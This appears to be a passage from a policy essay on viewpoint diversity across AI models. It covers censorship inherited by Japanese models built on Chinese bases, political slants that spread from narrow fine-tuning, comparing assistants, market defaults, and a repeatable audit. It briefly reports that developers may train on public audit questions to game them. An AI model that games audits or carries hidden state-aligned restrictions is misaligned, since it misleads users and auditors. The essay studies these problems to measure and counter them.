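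The four Japanese models behind this average differed widely. Two never used such phrases, one used them in 11% of its answers, and one in 35.7%. One model's answers included the claim that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. All four had received extra training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi couldn't tell why only two had lost the restrictions.

Some of the questions asked for help with spreading false information, so a refusal wasn't always political censorship, and one Llama model refused or hedged 21.3% of the time. The keyword count also missed answers that repeated the official position without refusing. Still, the Taiwan answer is hard to explain except by inheritance. Inheritance is possible but not inevitable, and a national label doesn't show whether it has happened, since Japanese public programmes had registered some models built on Chinese ones as "domestic base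 models".

A government can also build a model to promote its own views. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state interference or politically aligned national models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. A public model needs the independence from ministers that good public broadcasters have. If it helped users criticise foreign governments but not their own, that would be one sign that it lacked this independence.

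### Considered difference or noise

Small organisations can retrain open-weight models. Lightly tuned models often give unusual answers, but this doesn't mean anyone chose the views they express.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to prefer sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. Their answers to political questions also changed, in no clear partisan direction. The answers were more supportive of both gun rights and abortion than the original model's, and the reasons given were sometimes incoherent. The training may simply have taught the models to state opinions, which the original model avoided.

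*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned only on economic content with a left-wing or right-wing slant. The slant spread to other subjects. When asked about Black people, a right-tuned version attributed racial disparities mainly to skills rather than discrimination, and left-tuned versions showed some openness to political violence. GPT-4.1 isn't open-weight, but small organisations retraining open models could produce similar side effects without noticing.

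The sports result looks mostly like noise. The economics result has a consistent direction, but someone who wanted an assistant with free-market views didn't necessarily want its views on race. An assessor should count a retrained model as a new viewpoint only if its position stays the same when questions are reworded, people who hold that position accept the model's reasons for it, and the developer intended or disclosed the change.

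### What users can do

The easiest measure is to ask one assistant for several answers that reflect different values. Reworded prompts made models' metaphors more varied, and the survey's one-line instruction did the same for values. This approach is limited because, as Singer and Garzino Demo explain, a model told to criticise its own answer still relies on the same training. If that training didn't cover a particular chemical interaction, the model's criticism will miss it too. A user has reason to be suspicious if every objection is familiar and the assistant always returns to its first recommendation.

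Asking a second company's model is more useful for catching factual mistakes, though the two models may make some of the same ones. Asking it what the first answer left out works better than asking it to confirm that answer, because a request for confirmation invites agreement.

A tool could send each question to several models and show the answers side by side, since few people will copy every question into a second app. Americans who compared models' political answers this way noticed slants that a person reading one answer might miss. Comparing answers takes more reading, though, and writers who had two assistants felt overwhelmed more often. A better tool would list each position once, mark which models presented it, and group models that share a base model. The tool fails if users open it but read only their usual assistant's answer.

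### More competitors or fewer defaults

Regulators could try to add competitors, limit default placements or require interoperability. Limits on defaults might mean that people choose an assistant when they get a new phone. Interoperability would let people move their conversations and settings to a rival, or use several models through one app.

Suppose four assistants have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of usage. In one case, a new company takes 2 percentage points from the leader. In another, limits on defaults cut the leader to 40% and raise the other three to 20% each. The table gives the effective number of assistants in each case.

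| Market | No similarity | 80% similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| Fifth competitor with 2% | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Leader cut to 40% | 3.6 | 1.17 |

Limiting defaults adds much more diversity than adding a small competitor, but neither adds much while the models give similar answers. The market shares used here are invented, and a phone owner offered a choice may still pick the market leader. A small competitor is still worth having if it offers a view that no other model does.

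Interoperability would let one person easily compare several models. It could also backfire, because an assistant that receives years of someone's conversations can agree with that person from the first day. Either measure succeeds if more people encounter a second position, since market shares could even out without that happening.

### Would variety divide people or spread falsehoods?

Deliberately varied models might split the public into camps, each with an assistant that confirms its beliefs. They might also make false claims look respectable by presenting them as one more perspective.

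Wu and Bodhwani's recommendation to measure coverage and validity together is a fairly good answer to the worry about falsehood. Coverage is the share of the positions people actually support that an answer includes. Validity is the share of the positions in the answer that people actually support. If residents support four positions on car-free streets and an assistant lists three of them plus two others, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. A developer can't improve both scores by padding the list, because adding invented positions lowers validity.

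However, a view can have support and still be false, so on factual questions validity has to depend on evidence instead. Judging validity by support can also exclude a sound idea that nobody supports yet, so an assessor worried about lock-in should add some positions from other countries and periods.

The worry about camps is harder to dismiss. It applies most to a market of partisan assistants, where people can choose the one that flatters them, and much less to assistants that each present several views or to tools that show rival answers together. Developers should therefore show each user a range of views, and use partisan models mainly as sources for tools that show rival answers together. Some people will still choose only the assistant that agrees with them, but assistants that agree with every user already carry the same risk.

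### An audit to repeat at each release

An auditor could start with 60 questions, 40 open and 20 settled, and publish the reasons for classifying them that way. Ball and Hackemann want tests that cover political systems worldwide, go beyond the left-right divide, and don't depend on the developer's cooperation. The set should therefore include requests to criticise several governments, including the developer's own. The auditor would ask every major assistant each question ten times, in several wordings and languages, through the public app where possible.

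The survey by Zhang and colleagues is a good model for the human comparison group. A representative sample in each country would answer the same questions without AI, then choose among prepared answers that cover the known positions. People who hold each position would judge whether the assistants describe it fairly.

The auditor needs to compare each new release with the previous one, and to measure how much two runs of the previous release differ, because a change no larger than that difference could be chance. The auditor should weight each assistant by time spent or sessions to estimate which views people hear. It should also count every assistant equally, grouping products that share a model, to see which views remain available.

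A release would count as an improvement if the average user sees more supported positions, no position disappears from the market, and answers to the settled questions get no less accurate. Suppose three assistants have 60%, 30% and 10% of use, and each person uses only one. All three present two positions on the car-free streets, broad expansion and no change, and the smallest also presents a congestion charge. The average user sees 2.1 positions. If the largest assistant adds expansion with exemptions, the average rises to 2.7. If the smallest also drops the congestion charge, the average is 2.6, which is still higher than before, but the audit should record a failure because no assistant presents the charge any more.

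Overall scores can hide such a loss. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction is wrong about only a tenth of the answers, but it leaves out the third view entirely.

Developers may train on the questions once they are public, so the auditor should keep half of them secret and replace some each time. The list of positions will also become outdated, and an assistant that proposes something new will get no credit for it. Someone should therefore read the answers that fit no category and decide which to add to the next list.
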